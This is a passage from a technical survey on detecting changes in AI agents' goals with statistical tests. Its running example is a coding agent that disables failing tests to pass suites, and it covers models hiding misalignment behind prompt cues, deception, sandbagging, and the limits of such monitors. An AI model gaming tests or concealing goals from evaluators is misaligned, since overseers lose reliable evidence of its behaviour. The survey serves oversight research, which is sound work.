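where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is 1.645 for a 5 percent false-alarm rate. For 80 percent power, change A ($\delta=0.05$) needs about 620 held-out runs and change B ($\delta=0.005$) about 62,000. These totals cover both agents but leave out the training runs, so an even split would double them. At \$5 per run, the lower end of Bhardwaj's range for a complex agent, the new agent's 31,000 held-out runs alone would cost \$155,000. A real classifier would also be less accurate than the ideal one and need still more.

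### Using probabilities instead of accuracy

Much of this disadvantage comes from using accuracy as the statistic. Under change B, patches and rewrites make up 95 percent of runs, and both agents produce them equally often. The classifier can only guess which agent produced these runs, but accuracy gives a lucky guess the same weight as a certain classification of a run with a disabled test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab acknowledge that scoring predictions only as right or wrong can produce high variance.

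Suppose the tester counts only disabled tests and compares equal numbers of runs from each agent. If the reference agent has none and the new agent has $k$, the chance that random labels would assign all $k$ to the new agent is about $1/2^k$. Five disabled tests are enough for an alarm, since 1/32 is below 0.05. The new agent has an 80 percent chance of producing five within about 670 runs, so the test needs about 1,340 runs across both agents, compared with 62,000 for accuracy.

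That tester knows what to look for. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, propose a statistic that could get some of the same benefit without this knowledge. Many classifiers can estimate the probability $p(\tau)$ that a run came from the new agent. With equal numbers of runs, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{p(\tau)}{1-p(\tau)}=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}.$$

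The statistic is the average logarithm of this ratio over the new runs, and a permutation test gives the p-value. Under change B, an ideal classifier gives patches and rewrites a probability of one half. The logarithm of their ratio is therefore zero, so they add no noise to the statistic. A single disabled test adds a very large amount to it.

No test can be more powerful than one that uses the exact ratio. Cai and colleagues prove that their version, which uses estimated probabilities, approaches this limit if the estimates become accurate for every possible observation. They call this condition strong and artificial. With 1,000 new runs, a classifier would see only about ten examples of disabled tests, so its estimates for them could be poor. In simulations with 100 observations per group and a difference in means, the probability tests still outperformed accuracy tests that used the same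 kinds of classifier. MMD was among the best methods in those simulations, but it fell behind when the groups differed only in how their variables were correlated.

The tester can also save runs by not splitting them into training and test sets. Hediger and colleagues do this with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each train on a random draw of the data. For any given run, about a third of the trees were trained without it and can classify it fairly, so every run serves for both training and testing. The resulting errors aren't independent, so the tester needs a permutation test that retrains the forest after each shuffle of the labels. In their simulations, avoiding the split increased power substantially. They found that forests were especially good at detecting changes in individual variables, whereas kernel tests could do better when the change was mostly in how variables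 were related.

They also describe a problem that arises when the reference set is much larger than the new one. Suppose there are nine reference runs for each new run and the agent has undergone change A. Rewrites are more common under the new agent, but a rewrite still has only a 13 percent chance of being a new run. The classifier with the fewest errors therefore labels every run "reference", which makes it 90 percent accurate but useless for the test. The solution is to label a run "new" whenever its probability of being new exceeds 10 percent, the overall share of new runs, and to average the error rates of the two groups.

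### Black-box shift detection

A tester who already has a predictor that sorts runs into kinds can use black-box shift detection, which applies a two-sample test to the predictor's outputs instead of to the runs. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces the method with a medical example. A model that classifies chest X-rays detects pneumonia in 0.1 percent of patients for several months, then in 5 percent. Because the model stayed the same, the patient population must have changed.

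Let $y$ be the true kind of run, such as its ending, and $\hat y$ the predictor's output. The label-shift assumption is that the shares of the kinds may change but runs of each kind look the same as before. The predictor then makes the same errors on each kind, and

$$P_{\text{new}}(\hat y)=\sum_y P_{\text{ref}}(\hat y\mid y)\,P_{\text{new}}(y).$$

For example, suppose a predictor labels 80 percent of real rewrites and 10 percent of all other runs as "rewrite." Rewrites make up 25 percent of the reference set, so the predictor gives that label to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 27.5 percent, of runs. Under change A, this rises to 34.5 percent. A ten-point change in behavior thus produces a seven-point change in the outputs, and someone who knows the error rates can calculate the true share of rewrites: (0.345 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.35.

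This would fail if the predictor predicted "rewrite" equally often for rewrites and other runs. In general, the confusion matrix, which records how often each true kind receives each prediction, must be invertible. Lipton and colleagues prove that under these conditions the distribution of outputs changes if and only if the shares of the kinds change. The predictor can be biased or inaccurate, although a better one gives the test more power.

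One experiment applied this method to images of handwritten digits, with some of the fives removed from one set. Without a shift, the false-alarm rate was correct. With half the fives removed, a test on the outputs of a small neural network detected the change more often than a kernel test on the images, and almost as often as a test that used the true labels.

Every kind of run that the new agent produces must also occur in the reference data, which is a problem for anyone looking for new goals. Change B violates this condition because the reference agent never disables a test, so the reference set contains no examples from which to learn how the predictor treats such runs. The tester would have to write or provoke some.

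The label-shift assumption can fail when an agent does the same kind of thing in a new way. Suppose the agent makes patches as often as before but now adds long comments, and the predictor misclassifies 20 percent of patches as rewrites instead of 10 percent. It will then label 0.70 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 34.5 percent of runs as rewrites, the same figure as for change A, although the agent rewrites modules no more often than before.

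The failure can also hide a change. An agent might stop adding skip markers and rename the test file so that the test software no longer finds it. A predictor trained on skip markers could classify these runs as small patches. Lipton and colleagues point out that identical distributions always give identical outputs. An alarm is therefore still evidence of some difference, but unchanged outputs don't prove that the agent is unchanged.

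They also suggest a way to check the assumption. The tester reweights the reference runs to match the estimated new shares of each kind, then uses a kernel to compare them with the new runs. If a clear difference remains, the change in shares alone can't explain the shift. This may be the more interesting result for agents, since it can reveal that an agent is doing something familiar in a new way, but the check will miss any difference the kernel isn't sensitive to.

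### An early comparison on images

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these approaches on two collections of small images. They added noise, rotated images, removed examples of one class and made other changes, at several strengths and affecting 10, 50 or 100 percent of the images. All tests used a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The shares of shifts that four of the methods detected were:

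| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box detection with class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Black-box detection with the predicted class only | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on raw images | 28% | 55% | not run |

Black-box detection with class probabilities was the best method overall, even though many of the shifts broke the label-shift assumption. Noise and rotation probably make an image classifier less confident, which changes its probabilities before it changes the predicted class. The classifier two-sample test did badly with 100 images or fewer because it had only half of them to train on.

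These results come from image classifiers of the 2010s, so they are not direct evidence about agents. They also overstate how well the tests would detect rare changes such as change B, which affects 1 percent of cases. Even when a shift affected 10 percent of images, the best method detected it only 54 percent of the time with 1,000 images.

Rabanser and colleagues also found harmless shifts. Their tests detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed were random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. To judge whether a shift was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues took the images that a classifier most confidently assigned to the new set, obtained their true labels and checked whether the original model still classified them correctly. A tester could similarly read the most distinctive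 agent runs, but the runs have no true labels for the agent's goal.

### Testing a behavior score by betting

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, bring the idea to language models. They give the same prompts to a reference model and a new one, and an automatic scorer gives each answer a behavior score between 0 and 1, for toxicity for instance. The test needs only black-box access. Its hypotheses are

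$$H_0: D(P_{\text{ref}},P_{\text{new}})\le\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: D(P_{\text{ref}},P_{\text{new}})>\epsilon,$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are now distributions of scores and $\epsilon$ is the amount of change that the tester will tolerate. To measure the distance $D$, a small neural network $\phi$ converts scores to numbers between $-q$ and $q$, with $q$ below one half. $D$ is the largest gap that any such network can create between the two models' averages, much like the gap that the witness function creates for MMD.

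The test works by betting against the null hypothesis. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. After prompt $t$, with scores $b_t$ for the reference model and $b'_t$ for the new one, the wealth becomes

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi_{t-1}(b_t)-\phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

The network $\phi_{t-1}$ has trained only on earlier prompts, so the bettor can't adjust a bet after seeing the result. If the null hypothesis is true, the numerator averages at most $1+\epsilon$, which never exceeds $e^\epsilon$, so the expected wealth can't grow. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is then at most 5 percent, even if the tester checks after every prompt.

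For change B, a detector could score a run 1 if the agent disabled the failing test and 0 otherwise. If the network has learned to output −0.45 for a score of 1 and 0.45 for a score of 0, and the tolerance is zero, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.9 when only the new agent disables the test and stays the same when neither does. Five such runs by the new agent bring the wealth to about 25 and trigger the alarm. This takes about 500 runs of each agent on average, plus the runs needed to learn the bet. A mistaken detection in a reference run would cut the wealth to a tenth of its value.

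In the main experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters on unsafe answers, saving ten versions of each during the process. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80 percent of the time. Detecting more heavily altered versions took fewer prompts. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5 percent when they compared a model with itself.

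They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and all five versions became more toxic. The most toxic one, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. At low tolerances the test flagged all five versions every time, using up to 4,000 prompts. A developer would want to catch this kind of side effect, though more toxic answers aren't in themselves evidence of a new goal.

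For translation, the tolerance was 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with plain prompts and the same model with worked examples in its prompts. The examples raised its average score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. Aya, a multilingual model, scored 0.297, and the test distinguished it from plain Llama 3 after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 repetitions. With larger models, the worked examples made a much bigger difference, so the same rule gave a tolerance of 0.0604. The test then found no difference above the tolerance between Llama and Aya in 600 prompts. Aya's average score was still about 50 percent higher than plain Llama's, but Llama with worked examples scored almost as high as Aya.

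A tolerance reduces alarms over small harmless shifts, but it depends on the size of a change rather than its importance. Even with a perfect detector, the distance for change B is below 0.01, because only 1 percent of runs differ and $\phi$ can vary by less than 1. A tolerance of 0.0604 would therefore make change B acceptable by definition, however many runs the tester collected. The tolerance is also hard to set precisely. In one check, the estimated distance between two models kept rising as the network received more training data.

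### Change B with a perfect detector and an imperfect judge

A program can detect disabled tests fairly easily. If an agent disables tests in 1 percent of its runs, a perfect detector has a 95 percent chance of finding a case within about 300 runs ($1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$). Even if 300 reference runs contain no disabled test, the reference agent might still disable tests in nearly 1 percent of its runs. So one disabled test is a good reason to read that run, but it doesn't show that the agent has changed.

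Many behaviors are harder to define, so the tester needs a judge model that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the judge flags 80 percent of the runs in which the agent disabled the test, along with 2 percent of all other runs. It flags 2 percent of reference runs. Under change B it flags 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 2.78 percent. To detect this rise with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the tester needs about

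$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,(0.02\times0.98+0.0278\times0.9722)}{0.0078^2}\approx4{,}700$$

runs per agent. That is still far fewer than the accuracy of an ideal classifier would require, but many times more than with a perfect detector.

The judge's false positives increase the number of runs needed more than its missed detections do. If the judge caught every disabled test but still flagged 2 percent of other runs, the tester would need about 3,100 runs per agent. If it flagged only 0.2 percent of other runs and its sensitivity stayed at 80 percent, the tester would need about 1,200.

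Having someone who can recognize a disabled test read the runs the judge flags can reduce the number of runs needed much further. In 375 runs of the new agent, the judge flags about ten, and there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of them contains a disabled test. Finding one wouldn't prove statistically that the agent had changed, but it would reveal the behavior.

The calculation also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both agents, which is the label-shift assumption again. If the new agent's writing style raised the false-positive rate from 2 to 2.8 percent, flags would increase just as they do under change B, even if the agent never disabled a test. Richter and colleagues found that random noise in the scores slowed detection but didn't change the eventual detection rate. Errors that differ between agents are more dangerous because more runs increase confidence in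 a false conclusion.

### What a score leaves out

The drawback of this efficiency is that the test can't detect changes in anything the score doesn't measure. *Failing Conceptually* (Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a classifier that identified shapes in simple images with 100 percent accuracy. When the size or position of the shapes changed, black-box detection using the predicted shape never found the shift, even with 10,000 images. Using class probabilities helped only in some cases and with many images. The classifier had probably discarded size and position because it didn't need them to recognize shapes.

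Richter and colleagues say their test isn't designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger. They also note that designing a measure of deception, or of deliberate underperformance on tests, is still an open problem or might be difficult with only prompts and answers. These behaviors would be among the most relevant to an agent's goals.

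Wijaya and colleagues address this by predicting several named properties, such as shape, size and position, and testing each one. This detected the shifts that the shape classifier missed and identified which property had changed. With agents, a tester could apply 20 behavior scores to the same runs. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent, each score would need a false-alarm rate of 0.25 percent. With the imperfect judge above, detecting change B would then take about 10,000 runs per agent, about twice the 4,700 needed with one score.

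Someone still has to think of the 20 behaviors. A classifier two-sample test on the full trajectories can suggest candidates. The tester can read the runs that the classifier most confidently labels "new" and write a score for whatever stands out. That score then needs testing on fresh runs, because it would show a large difference on the runs that inspired it even if the difference had arisen by chance.

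## Theory: when a change in behavior shows a change of goal

An alarm from a distribution-shift test shows that an agent's goal has changed only if three things are true:

1. The two distributions of trajectories really differ.
2. The difference comes from the agent's policy.
3. The policy changed because the agent now pursues something different, and changes in its abilities, beliefs or style can't explain the difference.

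The test can show only whether the distributions differ. Matching the tasks and environments lets us attribute any difference to the policy, but neither the test nor the matching explains why the policy changed.

Suppose that out of 1,000 updates to an agent, 20 change its goal, 600 change only other things about its behavior, and 380 change nothing. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power against every real change would raise, on average, 16 alarms over changed goals, 480 over other changes and 19 by chance. Only 16 of the 515 alarms, or 3 percent, would involve a changed goal, compared with 2 percent of all updates. Eliminating the 19 chance alarms would barely raise that share. The tester needs further evidence to tell whether an alarm reflects a changed goal or something else.

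### Ability, belief and style

If a coding agent starts giving up more often, it may have become less able to fix bugs, or it may have stopped trying as hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring ability first. In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. They also ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, and use its errors there to simulate the tower it would build if it measured just as carefully in the full task. Its goal-directedness is then

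$$\text{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}}-R_{\text{random}}},$$

where the three terms are the average results of the model, of random choices, and of a model that makes full use of its abilities. If random towers average 15 cm, full use of ability would give 17 cm and the model's towers average 16.5 cm, the score is 0.75. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 fell short of 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements.

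A tester could do the same before and after an update. If the agent can still find bugs and correct them as separate exercises, but gives up more often on the whole job, lost ability is a less likely explanation. It is still possible, because combining the steps may be a separate skill. A low score also doesn't show what the agent is pursuing instead.

Beliefs are harder to separate from goals. In change B of the running example, the agent might disable the failing test because it aims to make the test suite report success, or because it wrongly believes that the test is out of date. If both explanations make the observed actions equally likely, no number of such runs can distinguish them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the same problem with lying. A prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes,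 so that its false statement is honest. Or the model may be playing a character because it takes the prompt as a request to do so.

The agent may also have picked up a habit. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly skeptical. Similarly, a tester could tell the coding agent that a disabled test now counts as a failure, and score it that way. An agent that aims for a passing suite should then stop disabling tests, while a habit would probably persist.

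### When no test can detect the change

An agent's goal can also change without a distribution-shift test detecting it. Suppose that goals $g$ and $g'$ lead the agent to choose its actions with the same probabilities after every history that can arise on the sampled tasks. If the tasks and environment also stay the same, every factor in a trajectory's probability is equal under both goals, so $P_g(\tau)=P_{g'}(\tau)$ for every trajectory $\tau$.

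Now take any test with a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. If the goal is still $g$, all the runs come from $P_g$, and the test raises an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$. If the goal has changed to $g'$, the new runs come from $P_{g'}$. But that is the same distribution, so

$$\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid g')=\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid g)\le\alpha.$$

This holds for kernel tests, classifiers, judge models and people who read every run, however many runs they have.

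The limit weakens only gradually if the goals lead to different behavior on a small share $\varepsilon$ of tasks. With $n$ tasks in the sample, the chance of including at least one of these is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and therefore

$$\text{power}\le\alpha+1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If the old and new goals lead to different behavior on only one task in 10,000, a test with 1,000 tasks and a 5 percent false-alarm rate has at most a 14.5 percent chance of detecting the change.

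Two versions of an agent rarely have exactly the same policy. A retrained agent will at least phrase things differently, and a sensitive test may detect that. But if the new phrasing is equally likely under the old goal and a new one, detecting it is no evidence about which goal the agent has.

### The coin at the end of the level

Two goals can look the same in training. In the classic demonstration, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to reach it reliably. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skillfully,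 but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there. For example, an agent may be trained on game levels where "get the coin" and "go right" call for the same actions. If an agent that seeks coins were replaced with one that goes right, a two-sample test on those levels might pick up small differences in how the two agents jump, but both would end up at the coin.

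Even on the new levels, an agent can often get the coin without seeking it. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a program that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels. An agent trained in the original way got it in 59.13 percent, so its success rate is weak evidence that it was even partly seeking coins.

The agent might still have learned to seek the wall at the end of the level rather than to go right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. Testing these explanations therefore took two changes to the game, one to separate the coin from the end of the level and another to separate the wall from the direction.

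Moving the coin didn't change the agent's goal, because the agent had been heading to the right all along. A test comparing the agent's runs before and after the move could still raise an alarm, but the new levels would be the cause.

More varied training made the problem less likely. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

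### A condition missing from the sample

Language models can also learn behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless conversations and code with security holes, then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. With up to 90 percent insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4 percent of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways that the training examples had not been. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, even a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time.

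To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a misaligned answer, a tester would need 12 attempts with the cue and more than 740, possibly far more, without it. Adding more questions of the usual kind is therefore a poor substitute for finding the right cue. The experiment tested single answers from chat models, and a misaligned answer is weaker evidence of a goal than a series of actions that brings about an outcome. But an agent could hide a change of goal in the same way, by acting on the new goal only under conditions that the reference tasks don't include.

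### Why behavior leaves goals open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's goal from its behavior. It represents the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why behavior doesn't determine this function.

One reason is mostly a matter of notation. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to all of them, leaves the agent's choices the same in every environment, so these reward functions can be treated as one goal. The other reason is that different goals can lead to the same behavior in the environment where someone observes the agent. In their example, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get some reward from square y, which lies along the way.

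An observer also has to assume something about how the agent turns goals into actions. A common assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action $a$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(a)}$. $Q(a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect after taking the action, and $\beta$ determines how reliably it picks the better option. The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on $\beta$ times the difference in their $Q$ values.

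We can treat each ending in the running example as a single choice. Under change A, the ratio of patches to rewrites falls from 70:25 to 60:35, and its logarithm falls from 1.03 to 0.54. The agent may now see only half as much difference in value between a patch and a rewrite, or $\beta$ may have halved, which would make the agent less consistent in pursuing the same goal. The share of runs in which the agent gives up favors the first explanation, because halving $\beta$ would have raised that share from 5 to about 14 percent, and it stayed at 5. But this argument works only if the Boltzmann model is right.

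*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that an observer who assumes the agent always acts optimally has no guarantee of inferring the right goal if that assumption is even slightly wrong. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model can still identify the best policies if the agent chooses the best action most often and every other action sometimes. Under any of the standard models, the guarantee fails if the observer is wrong about how the environment responds to actions or how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. For example, an agent that gives up sooner may care less about fixing bugs, discount distant success more, or expect further attempts to fail. However, these proofs count an inference as correct only if it gives exactly the right optimal policies, and a small mistake may often do little harm.

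### Choosing tasks that separate goals

Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose the environments can learn much more about an agent's goals. Adding walls to their grid reveals whether the agent will take a detour to reach y, and how much farther it will walk for x.

If the observer can design any environment, a small number of environments is provably enough to estimate how much the agent values each situation. The observer first offers the agent choices between pairs of situations to find the best and the worst, which are scored 1 and 0. For each remaining situation, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. If it prefers to stay when the gamble has a 50 percent chance of the best, the situation is worth at least 0.5. Each adjustment of the odds halves the remaining uncertainty, and one environment can test many situations at once.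 For 100 situations and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 21 environments.

The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally, that its reward function is the same in every environment, and that the observer sees its complete policy. Amin and Singh themselves call unlimited control over the environment unrealistic. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider the assumptions unlikely to hold for language model agents. They also point out that an agent with unwanted goals might behave well when doing so serves those goals, so a carefully chosen environment could produce misleading results.

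A new environment can reveal an existing difference in beliefs as well as a difference in goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI system that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how often each leads to every combination of blood pressure and outcome. Two different causal models fit all these frequencies. Patients then start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The treatments now succeed with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other. Two systems with the same goal but different models could therefore have behaved identically before the second drug and choose opposite treatments afterward.

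Choosing tasks is still worthwhile, even without a guarantee. Suppose the agent in change B disables tests only on the 5 percent of bugs it can't fix, and does so 20 percent of the time on those bugs. A tester who uses only such bugs needs 14 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a disabled test, compared with about 300 runs on ordinary tasks. If the task also states that the test is correct, the agent is less likely to have disabled it because it mistakenly believed the test was wrong.

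### Does a language model have goals to change?

According to an influential view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal to the extent that attributing the goal to it helps predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a number. For example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Someone who knows nothing about the mouse's goal gives each direction a probability of one half, which has a natural logarithm of −0.69. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction based on a goal of getting cheese has an average log probability of −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and a goal that the agent can't influence always scores zero.

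A tester could use recorded trajectories to calculate the score for "fix the bug" and "make the suite pass" before and after an update. But two goals that predict the same actions get the same score, so the tester still needs tasks on which the goals predict different actions. The score also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that reaches it 80 percent of the time, so the score would not reveal a complete reversal of the mouse's goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple remedy, making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

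Arghal and colleagues argue that behavior isn't enough to identify an agent's goals and that researchers should also examine the model's internal states. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move to a goal square in grids with sides of 7 to 15 squares and varying numbers of walls. Rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference to how close the agent's moves were to optimal, but adding a useless key did affect its moves. The agent picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, but an observer might infer from this behavior that it had a new goal of collecting keys.

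Arghal and colleagues then trained classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The better kind identified about 70 percent of squares correctly. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid while the goal stayed the same. But some of these moves must have matched by chance, since only four moves are possible. Overall, about 87 percent of the agent's moves were right on the real grid, compared with 82.5 percent on the reconstructed one. When the researchers edited the activations, the agent's moves changed only if they edited all layers at once, so it is unclear how much the agent relied on the grid that the classifiers reconstructed.

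*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger causal evidence. The researchers found components of a coding model that represent its next step, such as checking for palindromes, and could redirect the model by changing what these components read. The model keeps working out the step afresh from the task description instead of storing it. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that this counts as having a goal if a goal only has to be represented whenever it affects behavior, but not if a single representation has to last until the goal is achieved. However, the prompt spelled out these steps, so finding an aim that nobody wrote down could be much harder.

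Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach measures an objective property of the agent. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and an observer can always divide the possibilities more finely. They also argue that different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only a network's weights couldn't identify which task that network had learned. This is weak evidence about language models, because the other researchers looked at activations during a task instead of raw weights. The problem of how finely to divide goals is more serious. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations, but accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state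 their assumptions.

The definition of a goal-relevant change compares only two named accounts of the agent's goal, which avoids part of this problem. But the result depends on which accounts the tester chooses. Disabling a test may fit "finish quickly" as well as it fits "make the suite pass". To tell those two apart, the tester would need a task in which disabling the test takes longer than fixing the bug.

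## Experiments with known changes to the model, prompt or task

A test that can't detect changes researchers make on purpose is unlikely to detect a subtle change of goal. Most experiments with known changes address a commercial problem. Many companies offer open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, through an API, but customers can't see which model produces the answers. A provider can save money by storing the model's weights at lower precision (quantization) or by quietly serving a smaller model.

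### Telling models apart by their text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes that the customer send the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers using MMD. The kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word), because exact matches between whole answers would again be too rare to be useful.

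The kernel treats each position separately, so squared MMD is, apart from scaling, the sum over all positions of the squared differences in how often each token occurs there. It can therefore miss changes in how words combine. Suppose a model used to answer "keep logs" or "delete cache", each half the time, and now answers "keep cache" or "delete logs", also each half the time. Each word is as common in its position as before, so MMD is zero even though the advice has reversed.

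In the main simulations, each model continued 25 unfinished Wikipedia passages in five languages, about ten times per passage. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. Watermarking nudges a model's word choices so that someone can identify its text later. Power was much lower when the only change was reducing the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit precision.

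The test could also detect fine-tuning. After Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,000 examples in a single pass, the test distinguished it from the original more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test used Wikipedia passages. Replacing one model with another was easiest to detect. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap in every simulation, except for some swaps within the Llama family. For example, it distinguished the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-parameter version 75 percent of the time.

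Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (a given model from a given provider) in summer 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights, and 11 did. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But in this part of the study, the researchers didn't know what had changed. An endpoint could fail because the provider served a different model, quantized the weights or made an error in sampling words.

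The test by Gao and colleagues is less effective at detecting smaller changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made 58 variants of each of five models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise, with changes ranging from tiny to large. They measured how well each test separated altered models from unaltered ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670, while Chauvin and colleagues' own test scored 0.915 at about a thousandth of the cost. The newer test sends the model the single letter "x" many times and averages the log probabilities that the API reports for the first token of the reply. This can be enough to detect one step of fine-tuning, but a model's reply to "x" reveals almost nothing about how it will behave on real tasks.

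### Choices among equivalent tools

AgentProv, the test by Wang and colleagues, compares actions instead of text. One of its 20 templates asks the model to send a short greeting and offers tools for Gmail, Outlook and a generic mail server, any of which can send it. The tools have equally long descriptions and appear in random order, so that neither length nor order affects the choice. The tester runs each template 50 times and records which tool the model calls, with separate categories for malformed calls and for no call.

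The kernel works like the same-ending kernel in the running example, but it compares tool choices instead of endings and counts matches only within a template. The permutation test shuffles labels only within templates.

Wang and colleagues applied the test to 36 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. It detected a difference in all 630 pairs of different models and never detected one when comparing a model with itself. With ten runs per template instead of 50, it still detected 94 percent of the differences.

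Text works just as well for this purpose. The test by Gao and colleagues also rejected all 630 pairs, as did the one by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. The rank-based test takes one answer per prompt from the provider and many from the trusted model. It scores each answer by how highly the trusted model ranked its tokens, then finds where the provider's score falls among the trusted model's scores. If the models are the same, every position from lowest to highest is equally likely.

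The methods differ more when the provider adds a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's request. Wang and colleagues kept the weights of five small models fixed and added either a single space, a short sentence calling the model a helpful assistant, or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. They counted every rejection as a false positive:

| Test | What it compares | Space | Short | Long | Total |
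|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Tool choices | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 7% |
| Gao and colleagues | Text, position by position | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 67% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Ranks of the tokens | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 53% |

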